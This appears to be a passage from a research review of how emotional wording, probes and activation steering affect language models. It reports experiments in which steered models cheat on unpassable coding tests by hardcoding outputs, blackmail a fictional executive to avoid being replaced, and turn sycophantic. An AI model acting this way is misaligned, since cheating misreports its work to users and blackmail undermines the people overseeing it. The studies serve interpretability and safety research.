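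Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had replaced the attention weights separately for each review, without checking that any trained model would produce the replacements. A model computes its attention weights with parameters trained together with the rest of the network, so an arbitrary set of weights isn't a real alternative. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can be one explanation of a prediction without being the only one.

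The experiments in "Attention is not not Explanation" (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019) give some support to both sides of the debate over whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. When Wiegreffe and Pinter gave every word equal weight, the score on news topics fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, and they point out that attention can't explain much in a task that doesn't need it. The score for detecting diabetes in hospital records fell further, from 0.775 to 0.706. They then trained a second model to copy the first one's predictions while using attention weights as different as possible. It succeeded, scoring 0.905 on movie reviews, about the same as the original (0.902). But its weights were less useful in a simple network that saw one word at a time. That network scored 0.905 on the reviews with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and only 0.700 with the second model's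 weights. The original weights therefore contained information about which words mattered, even though other weights could produce nearly the same predictions.

Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that attention correlates weakly with other measures, and they advised caution to anyone looking for the one true explanation of a prediction. The remaining dispute is mostly about what "explanation" means. Attention weights can often give a reader a plausible summary, but a faithful account of what caused the output requires more evidence.

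Later researchers mainly worked on how to measure which input words mattered. Bastings and Filippova argue for methods built for that purpose, such as multiplying gradients by inputs or deleting words, because attention weights describe a single point in the computation. According to *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021), Serrano and Smith removed words in order of importance and watched how soon the model's decision changed. Rankings that combined attention with its gradient did better than rankings based on attention alone. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists several corrections to raw attention weights, including one that accounts for the size of the vector each weight multiplies. The vector's size matters because a weight of 0.6 on a vector of length 1 adds less than a weight of 0.2 on a vector of length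 5.

The dispute is unresolved, but it has led to a sensible practice. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) still cites both sides, treats attention as a partial view of the model, and checks that view by removing the sentences with the highest attention and measuring whether the prediction changes. For emotional prompts, a diagram of attention weights can suggest a hypothesis, but testing it requires changing the input or the weights. Much of the original dispute concerned recurrent networks with one attention layer. Transformers mix information between tokens at every layer, which makes raw weights harder to interpret, but they also depend far more on attention, so changing the weights may have larger effects.

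### A message that drew attention and changed nothing

*Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* provides the most direct comparison of attention and behaviour for emotional messages. Santana and Vico gave Qwen3.5-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters, tasks that required a command-line tool, and made the tool return an error every time. They sent a message once the model had tried at least five times and its uncertainty about the next token had risen well above its baseline. They ran each of 50 tasks under six conditions, for a total of 300 episodes.

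One condition had no message. Another had a technical, impersonal message that said permissions might be the problem and suggested a different approach. The main emotional message was reassuring and in the first person. It began "I can see you're having difficulty with this", told the model that the failure wasn't its fault, and said that it could stop or try something else. A scrambled version contained the same words in random order. The last two messages completed a two-by-two design, with the technical content in the first person and the reassuring content as an impersonal system notice.

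The researchers measured how often the model gave up on the task and how much of the attention from its last 50 generated tokens went to the message. They call the attention figure a mean weight, but it must be the whole message's combined share, because the weights sum to one and some values are as high as 0.55. The table's word counts and per-word shares are calculated from the published messages and results.

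| Message | Words | Share of attention | Share per word | Gave up | Mean attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | | 8% | 33.2 |
| Technical, impersonal | 24 | 0.250 | 0.010 | 8% | 33.4 |
| Technical, first person | 30 | 0.295 | 0.010 | 12% | 32.7 |
| Reassuring, first person | 36 | 0.427 | 0.012 | 36% | 26.7 |
| Reassuring, impersonal | 42 | 0.466 | 0.011 | 14% | 31.0 |
| Scrambled | 36 | 0.548 | 0.015 | 8% | 33.3 |

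The scrambled message received the most attention, but the model behaved as it did with no message. The coherent first-person message received less attention but made the model give up in 18 of 50 episodes, compared with 4 of 50 for the scrambled one. A message can therefore receive a lot of attention without affecting whether the model stops. The two messages contained the same words, so the words alone can't explain the difference either.

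Santana and Vico attribute the order of the attention shares to lexical surprise, meaning that unusual text attracts more attention. Message length is a simpler explanation for much of the order, because the four coherent messages rank the same by attention as by word count, and their shares per word are nearly equal. Surprise probably does explain why the scrambled message drew 28% more attention than the coherent message with the same words.

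The two-by-two design is less conclusive than the headline result. Changing the technical message to the first person raised the rate of giving up by 4 percentage points, and making its content reassuring raised the rate by 6. If these effects added up, the reassuring first-person message would produce a rate of 18%, half of what the researchers observed. They conclude that the effect requires both features together. However, this interaction was statistically significant only for the number of attempts (p = 0.046), not for giving up (p = 0.107). The sample is small, so the combined effect may be real, but it should be replicated before anyone theorizes about why the model responds to a person who reassures it.

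A simpler possible explanation for the 36% is that the model is acting on permission, since the first-person message includes "You can stop if you want". The impersonal version makes the same offer more weakly, with "The option to stop is available", and Santana and Vico acknowledge that this difference could account for part of the result. Because the permission changes what the model may do, the message isn't emotional wording in the strict sense, which would leave the task unchanged.

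They also trained eight probes, simple classifiers that detect a concept from the model's activations, on 10,000 short stories about emotions such as desperation, calm and resignation. Seven of the eight probe scores were about the same after the impersonal reassuring message as after the first-person one. The score for "resigned" was 1.24 after the impersonal message, 1.20 after the first-person one and 0.49 after the scrambled one. Yet the model gave up in only 14% of the impersonal episodes, so the probe scores don't predict the behaviour any better than attention does. The scores may also be unreliable here, because the researchers trained the probes on stories and applied them to a model that was calling a broken tool.

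Santana and Vico describe attention as necessary but not sufficient for the change in probe scores, but their data show only that it isn't sufficient. Every message drew at least a quarter of the attention, so they didn't test whether the scores still change when a model attends little to a reassuring message.

The result comes from one small model, and 24 of its 32 layers use linear attention, a variant that needs less computation. The researchers read the attention weights in only the last of the other eight layers, and only for the 36 tasks in which all five messages were sent. The message could have had its effect through earlier layers. The experiment measures whether a model stops, and the tool never works, so it doesn't test whether emotional wording makes answers more accurate. The paper lists no journal or conference, so it may not have been peer-reviewed. Vico is the founder and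 chief executive of DigitalIA Cloud, which supplied the computing hardware.

The attention shares also measure attention to the message, not to the instruction. They count strongly against the idea that emotional text works simply by attracting attention, but Li and colleagues propose that it redirects attention to the task. Because the weights sum to one, a larger share for the message leaves a smaller share for everything else combined, including the task. To test Li and colleagues' proposal, researchers would need to split that remainder into the task, the earlier tool calls and the model's own text.

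### Editing the weights

Santana and Vico suggest intervening on the model's internals next, since reading attention weights can't establish a cause. For emotional prompts, a researcher could record the attention weights on the instruction tokens under two prompts of equal length, one with the career sentence and one with a neutral sentence. They would then rerun the emotional prompt with the instruction weights replaced by those from the neutral prompt, and rescale the remaining weights so that each set still sums to one. If the attention explanation is right, this should remove the gain in accuracy, and giving the neutral prompt the instruction weights from the emotional one should produce it.

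Blocking attention to the career sentence in every layer would not distinguish between the five explanations. In a decoder-only model, information from the sentence can reach later tokens only through attention, so blocking all of that attention amounts to deleting the sentence, and the gain would disappear under any of the explanations.

Overwriting attention weights can also damage a model, because the new weights may not suit the activations they apply to. Wiegreffe and Pinter raised a similar objection against Jain and Wallace. A control would swap the weights on an equal number of other tokens, such as words in the movie review, and check that accuracy doesn't fall by as much. The best test items would be questions that the model gets right about half the time, because a small shift would affect accuracy most on those.

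## Probes: what a model represents when it reads emotional wording

Attention weights can show that a model drew on the word "career", but not what it represented when it did, so researchers use probes to find out. An emotion probe is a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to an emotion concept, and its reading at a token measures how far the activations there point in that direction. Sofroniew and colleagues built probes for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and other researchers have since repeated parts of the work on open-weight models.

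### Building an emotion vector

Researchers find the direction for "desperate" by collecting many texts that share that emotion and little else, then looking for what the model's activations on those texts have in common. Sofroniew and colleagues used short stories on 100 topics, each about a character who felt one of 171 emotions. The stories never named the emotion, because a vector built from stories full of the word "desperate" might only detect the word.

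Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, followed the same procedure with Gemma 2 27B, a base model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 again wrote the stories, 12 for each pairing of topic and emotion, for a total of 205,200. Hollowell read 300 of them and judged that 298 clearly conveyed the intended emotion. None used the banned word. No second reader checked those judgements.

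The model then reads every story while the researchers record its activations. They average the activations within each story, starting from the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be clear. For each emotion e, they average over all its stories and subtract the average over all 171 emotions:

u(e) = mean(e) − mean(all emotions)

Every emotion has stories on the same 100 topics, so the subtraction cancels most of the subject matter. The remaining vector can still contain unrelated features of the text. To remove these, the researchers record activations on emotionally neutral dialogues and find the directions p(1), p(2) and so on along which those activations vary most, taking enough of them to cover half of the variation. They then subtract the part of each emotion vector that lies along these directions:

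v(e) = u(e) − Σ (u(e) · p(k)) p(k)

As an invented example, suppose activations have only two components, the raw vector for "desperate" is (4, 3), and neutral text varies only in the second component. Removing that component gives the cleaned vector (4, 0). At a token with activations (2, 7), the reading along the raw direction is 5.8, mostly from the second component, which has nothing to do with emotion. The reading along the cleaned direction is 2.

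The cleaning can only remove variation that appears in the neutral dialogues. As Hollowell notes, Sofroniew and colleagues say they can't be certain that their vectors "capture all or only the emotion concepts we intend".

### Meaning and surface words

A probe could give a high reading for an emotional prompt by responding to its vocabulary alone. Sofroniew and colleagues tested this with prompts that were identical except for the dose of a painkiller. The dangerous dose raised the reading for "terrified" in the later layers. Only a number had changed, so the model must have combined it with the rest of the prompt. They also compared statements of a feeling with their negations. A probe that responded only to the word "nervous" would give the same reading for someone who said they were not nervous, but readings in the later layers distinguished the statements from their negations.

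The painkiller result doesn't show whose terror, if anyone's, the vector represents. People associate an overdose with fear even when nobody in the text is afraid, so a vector for danger would behave in much the same way.

These tests are better evidence of contextual meaning than the overall arrangement of the vectors, which gets more attention. Vectors for similar emotions usually point in similar directions. Researchers often summarise the arrangement with principal components, the directions along which the vectors differ most. The first component tends to match valence, or how pleasant an emotion is, and the second sometimes matches arousal, or how intense it is.

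Much of that arrangement exists before the model does any processing. Hollowell repeated the analysis on Gemma's token embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that represent tokens before the first layer. The main direction there had a correlation of 0.48 with human ratings of valence, compared with 0.72 at layer 31 of 46. The stories differ in vocabulary even without the emotion words, and that difference alone separates pleasant stories from unpleasant ones fairly well. Arousal depended much more on later processing, with its correlation rising from 0.18 at the embeddings to 0.67 at layer 31.

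### From the user's message to the reply

A model that reads "I'm terrified of losing my job" could represent the user's fear and then write either a fearful reply or a reassuring one. To distinguish these cases, Sofroniew and colleagues took readings at the end of the user's message and at the token just before the reply.

Across emotions, the readings at the two points had a correlation of only 0.11, so knowing which emotions were strong at the end of the user's message barely helps predict which were strong just before the reply. The later reading better predicted the emotional content of the reply. Its correlation with the readings on the reply was 0.87, compared with 0.59 for the earlier reading.

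These figures are best treated as approximate. If all three correlations described the same set of readings, the two earlier points together would predict the reply's readings almost perfectly, which is hard to believe. They may describe different sets of readings, and then 0.11 and 0.59 aren't directly comparable. The 0.87 could also be partly due to position, since the token just before the reply is next to the text it predicts.

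The reading for "loving" rose before the reply whatever the user's tone. Together with the weak correlation of 0.11, this is good evidence that Claude Sonnet 4.5 doesn't simply copy the user's emotion into its answer. It also means that prompts with very different emotions, such as worry and anger, can lead to a similar state when the answer begins. Such prompts may then affect the answer in similar ways, even though the model represents the user's feelings differently. That could be one reason why changing the emotion in a prompt often makes little difference to accuracy, although nobody appears to have tested it.

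The career sentence also differs from a message written by a user in distress. The user says that the answer matters and only implies a feeling. A researcher would need to compare the sentence with a neutral control to find out whether it raises a probe's reading for worry or for care, or has little effect.

### Two speakers

Sofroniew and colleagues found separate representations for the emotion of the present speaker, whose turn the model is processing, and the emotion of the other speaker. The user is the present speaker during the user's turn. When the reply begins, the assistant becomes the present speaker and the user becomes the other speaker.

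A researcher who measures only the present speaker's emotion might find that "nervous" is high during the user's message and low at the start of the reply. The model may still represent the user's nervousness, but along a direction the researcher didn't measure. A study of the career sentence would therefore need probes for both the present speaker's emotion and the other speaker's. If the sentence affected the answer through the user's apparent worry, you would expect the other-speaker probes to detect that worry while the model writes.

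### No lasting state found

Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a probe that would show a character's emotional state throughout a conversation, even when the emotion wasn't relevant to the current sentence, but they didn't find one. As Hollowell describes the attempt, their probe gave very low readings on natural text, and the passages with the highest readings contained little discernible emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues concluded that the probe had overfitted, meaning that it had learned quirks of its training examples.

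Their other emotion vectors are local. A reading reflects the emotion that matters at that point in the text, and it can change as soon as the text moves on. An emotional sentence at the start of a long prompt therefore probably doesn't put the model into a mood that lasts until the answer. The sentence would have to influence the answer in another way, for example if later tokens drew on it through attention.

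Failing to find a representation with linear probes is weaker evidence than finding one, because these probes can detect only linear representations in the activations. Hollowell quotes Sofroniew and colleagues' suggestion that some of the structure might lie in "conjunctions or combinations of multiple linear representations", or in the stored values that attention draws on. Neither study measured these.

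### The same probes in other models

Emotion vectors could be peculiar to Claude, so replications in other models matter. Studies most often compare the vectors' principal components with human ratings of emotion words.

| Study | Model | Correlation with valence | Correlation with arousal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sofroniew and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Hollowell | Gemma 2 27B, base | 0.72 | 0.67 |
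| van der Ben and colleagues | Apertus-8B | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| van der Ben and colleagues | Gemma 4 E4B | 0.83 | 0.41 |

The last two rows come from *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026), which tested two small models with far fewer stories, nine per emotion. Both rows use stories written by Gemma and show the best value over all the layers tested, so they are slightly higher than results from a layer chosen in advance would be. The choice of layer matters a lot in Gemma 4 E4B, whose valence correlation on stories written by Apertus peaked at layer 16 or earlier and was near zero by layer 18.

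Valence appears in every model, but arousal is less reliable. When van der Ben and colleagues used the stories written by Apertus, the arousal correlation never exceeded 0.21 in either model. Hollowell found an arousal axis in Gemma 2 only with the full set of 171 emotions and only in the later layers. With random subsets of 27 emotions, the median correlation fell to 0.43, so Hollowell doesn't count arousal as replicated. This makes emotional prompts harder to study, because urgent or pressuring wording differs from calm wording mainly in intensity.

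*Gemotions*, an unreviewed replication on a compressed version of Gemma 4 31B, reports a similar result. Valence was the main axis at all 11 layers tested, while the second axis separated hostile emotions such as "vindictive" from tranquil ones such as "serene" and didn't clearly match arousal. These findings are worth following up, but they don't count as independent confirmation.

Reichman, Avsian and Heck (2025), in *Emotions Where Art Thou*, started with neutral sentences rewritten to express various emotions. They extracted the main directions of variation from the activations of Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Ministral, then checked whether eight collections of human writing produced a similar structure in the activations. The collections were in six languages, including English, and ranged from Reddit comments to German plays of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. The average direction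 for each emotion was similar for the rewritten sentences and the human writing, with cosine similarities of 0.83 to 0.94, where 1 means the same direction.

Similar directions don't make the emotion of a single text easy to identify. Reichman and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the activations and tested them on the human writing. The classifiers were right only 39% to 47% of the time, which is well above the 17% expected from guessing among six equally common emotions but too low to reliably show how a model represents one user's sentence. Emotions in human writing are often mixed or ambiguous, so some of the errors probably come from the labels.

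Tak and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models*, studied how models infer emotions from situations. They probed the models' activations for concepts from appraisal theory, the psychological theory that emotions depend on how a person evaluates a situation. They concluded that the models infer emotions through structures that resemble such appraisals. If that is right, a sentence about stakes with no emotion words could still affect the emotions a model represents, because it changes how someone would evaluate the situation.

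Hollowell found emotion vectors of this kind in Gemma 2 27B, a base model, so pretraining is enough to produce them. The training-text explanation requires this, but a model can represent emotions without having learned that people answer more carefully when the stakes are high.

### What the vectors respond to in ordinary text

Researchers often illustrate an emotion vector by showing the passages where its reading is highest. Hollowell checked which tokens produced these peaks in 47,274 documents. For 90 of the 171 emotions, the highest reading fell on a number, a punctuation mark, a blank space or a function word such as "the". Numbers were the most common of these, usually because a chat dataset had replaced people's names with labels such as "NAME_1". Random directions peaked on such tokens even more often (66%, compared with 51.5% for the emotion vectors in the same test), so this pattern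 is partly a general feature of extreme readings.

Of the top documents (20 per emotion), 148 contained the emotion word, but the highest reading fell on that word in only nine of them. This fits the evidence that the vectors don't simply detect vocabulary, but it also makes a single bright token in a shaded diagram a poor guide to what caused the reading. Hollowell found that the surrounding passages were usually emotionally appropriate, so averages over a stretch of text are safer.

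Closely related emotions are also hard to tell apart in this way. The vectors for "frightened" and "scared" shared 19 of their 20 top passages. The top-20 lists for sixteen kinds of fear had 320 places in total but only 72 different peaks, many in descriptions of bodily symptoms such as a racing heart. A claim that a prompt raised "scared" but not "frightened" would therefore need very good evidence.

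Many emotional prompts express mild distress, which is the hardest emotion to detect. For each emotion's vector, Hollowell measured how far the average reading on stories about that emotion was above the average on ordinary text, in standard deviations of the ordinary-text readings. The gap was 3.86 for "playful" but less than 1.2 for "troubled", "upset", "unhappy" and "hurt". If readings on ordinary text followed a bell curve, more than one in nine would be higher than the average reading on stories about feeling hurt.

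Probes give nonzero readings on ordinary text. In *Gemotions*, the average reading for "desperate" was the third highest of all the emotions, both on a general collection of documents and on chat transcripts. A high "desperate" reading after an emotional prompt is therefore informative only when compared with the reading after a neutral control.

### Readings during difficult tasks

Developers have begun to use these probes on their own models. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic (2026) reports readings from long transcripts in which the task itself went badly. In one, a software tool returned no output, and the model made 847 attempts to get around the problem. The "frustrated" reading peaked early, "desperate" built up gradually, and "sorry" rose towards the end as the model repeatedly redrafted an apology. In another, the model tried to prove an inequality that can't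 be proved. The "desperate" reading rose over repeated failures and dropped when the model settled for proving a trivial case.

Anthropic also averaged the readings over 40 cases of "answer thrashing", a rare failure in training in which the model repeatedly writes a word other than the intended one. Readings for "stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged" jumped at the first wrong answer, stayed high while the problem lasted, and returned to normal once the model recovered. Readings for "safe", "content" and "calm" moved in the opposite direction.

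These tasks raised emotion readings even though the user expressed no emotion. In an experiment with emotional prompts, a hard question might raise the "desperate" reading more than the added emotional sentence does, and the sentence's effect could differ between easy and hard questions. The cause of the readings is unclear from the transcripts. The model wrote comments such as "# This is getting desperate" in its code, so some of the "desperate" reading may come from text the model had already written.

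The wording of a question can also change what a reading appears to mean. Anthropic asked Claude Mythos Preview to choose between pairs of tasks, ranked the tasks by its choices, and compared the rankings with its emotion readings. With the standard question about preference, "awestruck" (0.50) and "amazed" (0.49) had the highest correlations. When the question asked about the most helpful option, "desperate" had the highest, at 0.48. This may be because the most helpful tasks often involve people in trouble. One highly rated task concerned a desperate business owner who had missed a loan deadline by three days. If so, the reading would reflect the person in the task rather than the model's attitude to the task.

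### Readable doesn't mean used

A probe can detect information that has no effect on the answer. Suppose that a model's output is 3a + 0b, where b is 1 when the user sounds worried and 0 otherwise. A researcher could tell from b whether the user sounds worried, but changing b would never change the output. Real networks are more complicated, and emotion information probably has some effect on their outputs, since it helps to predict text. But a probe's result alone can't show how much that information affects the answer to a particular question.

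Van der Ben and colleagues likewise note that their results don't establish whether a model uses the structure they found, and they propose steering as the test. Hollowell also describes all the evidence from Gemma 2 as observational. In Santana and Vico's experiment, the "resigned" scores poorly predicted when the model gave up. Sofroniew and colleagues went further by steering with their vectors, which provides a different kind of evidence from the readings.

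None of the readings described here measures whether a model answers more questions correctly. Testing for a link to accuracy would require readings on ordinary test questions, both with the career sentence and with a neutral sentence of the same length. The simplest prediction is that answers improve most on the questions whose readings change most. If the readings change as much on questions where the answers get worse as on questions where they improve, the emotion vectors don't explain the gain in accuracy, even if they clearly represent the user's worry.

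The comparison would also have to use questions that are equally difficult for the model, since its readings may be less stable when it is uncertain about the answer.

---

*This note is for the editor and is not part of the section.* The researcher's note on S4 (Sofroniew and colleagues) says a tool refused the paper's arXiv copy as "not to be used or sought elsewhere", and leaves it to you whether the page may be used. I found no decision, so I took nothing from the S4 page. The section's claims about the paper come from your brief, S1, S2 and earlier sections, which do draw on the page. If you clear it, I can add the test prompts, sample sizes and details of the speaker and lasting-state probes.

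## Interventions on internal activations and their effect on answers

A probe only reads a model's activations, so researchers use steering to test whether the reading matters. They take a vector v, such as the emotion vector for "desperate", and add a multiple of it while the model runs:

h′ = h + s × L × v / ‖v‖

Here h is the vector of activations at one token and layer, L is the typical length of such vectors at that layer, and s is the strength. A strength of 0.05 adds a vector 5% as long as a typical activation vector, and a negative strength pushes the activations away from the concept. The prompt stays the same, so a consistent change in the answers must come from the added vector.

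Adding a large enough vector in any direction can disrupt a network, so a steering effect doesn't show that the model relies on that vector when it isn't being steered. The usual control is to add a random vector of the same length. Researchers can also remove the part of the activations along a vector to test whether the model needs it.

### Cheating and blackmail

Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 on seven coding tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. The model could admit this or cheat, for example by writing the expected outputs into the code. As they increased the strength of the "desperate" vector from −0.1 to +0.1, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% to about 70%. Increasing the "calm" vector over the same range lowered the rate from about 65% to about 10%.

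One of the tasks was to add up a list of 100,000 numbers in under 0.0001 seconds, but Python's built-in function took about five times as long. The test lists contained evenly spaced numbers, which a short formula can sum instantly. The model could cheat by checking a few numbers for even spacing and then applying the formula, which would silently give wrong answers on other lists. It cheated 30% of the time without steering, every time with the "desperate" vector at +0.05 or the "calm" vector at −0.05, and never with the sign of either vector reversed.

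The model sometimes cheated without sounding emotional. In the example with increased "desperate" activation, it worked through the problem in an even, technical tone and then cheated. With reduced "calm" activation, its output included outbursts such as "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." and a question about whether it was supposed to cheat. A researcher who judged an emotional prompt only by the tone of the answers could therefore miss an effect on what the model does.

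The team also tested an earlier version of the model in a scenario set at a fictional company. The scenario reveals that another system is about to replace the model and that the executive in charge is having an affair. Without steering, the model blackmailed him in 22% of runs. Steering with the "desperate" vector at +0.05 raised the rate to 72%, and steering with the "calm" vector at −0.05 raised it to 66%. Reversing either vector brought the rate to zero.

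These opposite effects are a partial control, because general disruption would probably change the rate in the same direction whether the vector is added or subtracted. But the published plots compare emotion vectors only with one another, not with random vectors of the same length. This matters for blackmail, where adding "happy" and adding "sad" both lowered the rate. Both emotions may discourage blackmail, or adding many other vectors of that length might also lower the rate.

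Stronger steering toward an emotion did not always produce more of the behaviour. Blackmail peaked when "angry" was steered at about +0.025, then declined at higher strengths. At +0.1, the model angrily told the whole company about the affair, so it could no longer use the secret as a threat.

### Preferences and agreement

Probes can also predict the effects of steering. Sofroniew and colleagues had the model choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64, which ranged from being trusted with something important to defrauding elderly people. They converted the choices into Elo scores, the ratings used in chess. Readings from the "blissful" probe correlated with these scores at 0.71, and readings from the "hostile" probe at −0.74.

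Next, they steered on the words describing half of the activities and left the other half alone. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, a 212-point gain raises an activity's chance of being chosen over an equally rated one from 50% to 77%. Across 35 vectors, the size of the steering effect correlated at 0.85 with the original probe correlation. This is good evidence that the probes had found directions that affect the model's choices, though the effects took a steering strength of 0.5, which adds a vector half as long as typical activations.

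Steering towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more sycophantic, and steering away from them made it harsher. In one test, a user claims to paint disasters before they happen. The unsteered model politely explained that people remember coincidences and forget misses. When steered towards "loving" at a strength of +0.1, the model called the paintings a profound gift.

This matches Patel and Liang's finding that positive emotional wording in prompts makes answers more sycophantic. Kind words may make the model agree by raising "loving" or "happy", but the experiments used different models and neither tested the full sequence. "Calm" reduced cheating but raised sycophancy, so an emotional prompt that improves one kind of answer could make another kind worse.

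### Steering and accuracy

Cheating, blackmail and preferences are very different from the benchmark scores that emotional prompts are supposed to improve. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, tested accuracy directly, mainly with Qwen3-8B. Their method, E-STEER, replaces separate emotions with three scales from −10 to 10: valence, arousal and dominance (the feeling of being in control).

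They found directions for these scales with a sparse autoencoder, a small network attached here to the model's 17th layer. Its encoder rewrites the activations as a list of features, most of them at or near zero for any given text, and its decoder rebuilds the activations from that list:

z = encode(h), h′ = decode(z)

Because only a few features are active at once, each tends to correspond to something a person can recognise, which is rarely true of the original numbers. To find the features for valence, the researchers kept the task description fixed, changed its emotional label, and looked for the features that changed most and most reliably. They did the same for arousal and dominance. The decoder is linear, so raising the chosen features amounts to adding a fixed vector, as in ordinary steering, with the autoencoder used to choose the vector.

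The table shows the best setting on each scale and the change from the neutral setting of 0. All the changes are relative.

| Outcome | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on logic, code and mathematics | positive: +3.4% on average | +3: +4.7% | −6 for easier tasks, +3 for some harder ones: up to +14.5% |
| Probability of unsafe output | −3: −52.7% | −3: −21.7% | +6: −68.3% |
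| Success of a multi-step agent | −3: +16.0% | +3: +16.7% | +3: +28.0% |

In a repeat of the logic test with random sampling, accuracy rose from 57.5% at neutral valence to 60.7% at +3 and +6. Sun and colleagues report this as a 5.6% improvement, which is a relative figure; the absolute gain was 3.2 percentage points. In a second model, gpt-oss-20B, the gain was 2.6 points.

Accuracy was usually highest at moderate steering settings and dropped towards the extremes, which the researchers compare to people performing best at moderate arousal. But strong steering could produce much the same pattern simply by damaging the model. The best setting was also chosen from several, so its advantage over neutral has the same selection bias as that of the best of the eleven EmotionPrompt sentences.

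Only the logic test had a random control, in which randomly chosen features replaced the valence features. Accuracy varied across the settings by 34.1% with the valence features and by 3.4% with the random ones, measured as the gap between the highest and lowest scores divided by the average. The valence features therefore clearly have a specific effect. But most of that 34.1% must come from settings that lowered accuracy, because the best setting was only about 5.6% above neutral in the repeat test. That gain is not far above the 3.4% variation from random features, so the control is much stronger evidence that emotion features can change accuracy than that they can improve it.

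Some of the change in accuracy may also come from how often the model gives a readable answer. Positive valence produced a readable answer within the length limit 33.1% more often than negative valence did. If unfinished answers count as wrong, finishing more often can raise accuracy by itself. In the safety test, high dominance led to so many generic refusals that the share of valid answers dropped.

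The agent had separate modules for planning, for deciding whether to replan and which answer to choose, and for carrying out the plan. Emotion affected the execution module least, probably because that module mostly ran tools. The best setting for an individual module was not always the best for the whole system. For example, a valence of −3 produced the most workable plans, but +3 led to the most sensible choice among final answers.

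Steering toward positive valence helped the model on its own, while steering toward negative valence helped the agent. Sun and colleagues attribute this to task difficulty, since lower valence and higher dominance suited their harder tasks. They may be right, but this is another explanation fitted after the fact. Researchers could test it by ranking new tasks by difficulty and predicting the best setting for each before running them.

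### Sentiment that a model encodes and sentiment it uses

Removing a representation tests something different from adding one. Khan, Bin Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, studied two small Qwen2.5 models that had to label texts as positive or negative. They built eight emotion directions from 7,417 labelled texts. A simple classifier given only a tweet's readings along these directions identified its sentiment 88.66% of the time in the 0.5-billion-parameter model and 90.70% in the 3-billion one, so the models' activations clearly contained information about sentiment.

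Removing the part of the activations that lay along the eight directions lowered the models' own accuracy on tweets by 9.33 and 9.67 percentage points, to 77.83% in both cases. Removing a random subspace of the same dimension lowered it by less than one point.

That comparison isn't fair, because the emotion directions account for much more of the activations' energy (their squared length) than random ones do. In the larger model, removing the emotion directions changed 8.10% of the energy, against 0.35% for the random set. The researchers therefore scaled down the emotion removal until it changed as much energy as the random removal. The scaled-down removal still lowered scores more than the random one, but only by 2.39 points in the smaller model and 1.10 in the larger one. On movie reviews, the extra drop was 0.66 and 0.57 points, and neither was significant after a correction for multiple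 comparisons.

The matched test controls the size of the change more strictly, but it removes less of the emotion component. Energy grows with the square of the amount removed, so matching it meant removing only about 40% of the component in the smaller model and about 20% in the larger one, judging by the average energies, which left most of the emotional information in place. The full removal is a closer test of whether the models need these directions. It showed that the directions help, though the models still labelled more than three quarters of the tweets correctly without them. Attention may also have carried sentiment to later tokens in layers before the removal.

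Khan and colleagues also steered the models and compared the emotion vectors with 50 random directions. At a strength of 0.05, a direction from negative to positive emotions shifted the larger model's choice between "positive" and "negative" by 1.214 in log-odds, enough to turn an even choice into a 77 to 23 split. The strongest random direction shifted it by 0.590. The emotion direction had the larger effect only after the researchers removed variation found in neutral text from the vectors. Without this step, it shifted the choice by 0.276, less than the strongest random direction.

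A direction made from ordinary sentiment labels had a slightly larger effect (1.305) than the emotion direction. The two directions overlap a lot, so the emotion direction's effect on sentiment labels may not be specific to emotion. Khan and colleagues call the removal tests exploratory and say these tests don't establish a uniquely emotional mechanism.

### Emotional tone without a measure of accuracy

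Other interventions show that emotion directions control the emotional tone of text. In *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for the attention heads and neurons (the units of the feed-forward networks) that produce this tone in Llama-3.2-3B. They gave the model 480 short accounts of everyday events with no explicit emotion words, told it which emotion to reply in, and ranked the heads and neurons by how strongly each pushed the activations towards that emotion.

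Switching off the top two to four neurons in each layer sharply reduced the emotion reading, and switching off many more reduced it only slightly further. Switching off randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect. The researchers then combined the most important parts from all layers into what they call an emotion circuit and boosted it, with no emotional instruction in the prompt. GPT-4o-mini judged that the replies had the intended tone in 99.65% of test cases, compared with 91.22% for ordinary steering.

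Telling the model to reply with the emotion worked 98.96% of the time, so the circuit hardly improved on a prompt. In a repeat with Qwen2.5-7B, adding an emotion vector succeeded less than 5% of the time for anger, sadness, fear and disgust, while prompting succeeded at least 84% of the time. Wang and colleagues suspect that safety training made the model resist the negative vectors. Whatever the cause, prompts changed the tone by some means that adding the vector did not reproduce, and a similar gap could exist for accuracy.

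Steering the tone works even in very small models. Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, steered nine models with 124 million to 3 billion parameters. A separate emotion classifier found the intended shift in 37 of 40 scenarios. The change could be abrupt, as in GPT-2, where raising the strength of "calm" from 0.01 to 0.02 lowered the classifier's probability of anger from 0.945 to 0.041.

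But steering sometimes made the text incoherent. When the strength rose from 0.005 to 0.05, the perplexity of base Llama-3.2-3B's text rose from 14.9 to 1,869.8, while GPT-2's rose only from 29.8 to 52.1. Some Gemma-3 models began to repeat themselves, and Qwen models produced Chinese words in English text. A benchmark score for a model producing such text would mostly measure the damage from steering. Neither study measured whether the steered answers were correct.

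### The same emotion from a prompt and from a vector

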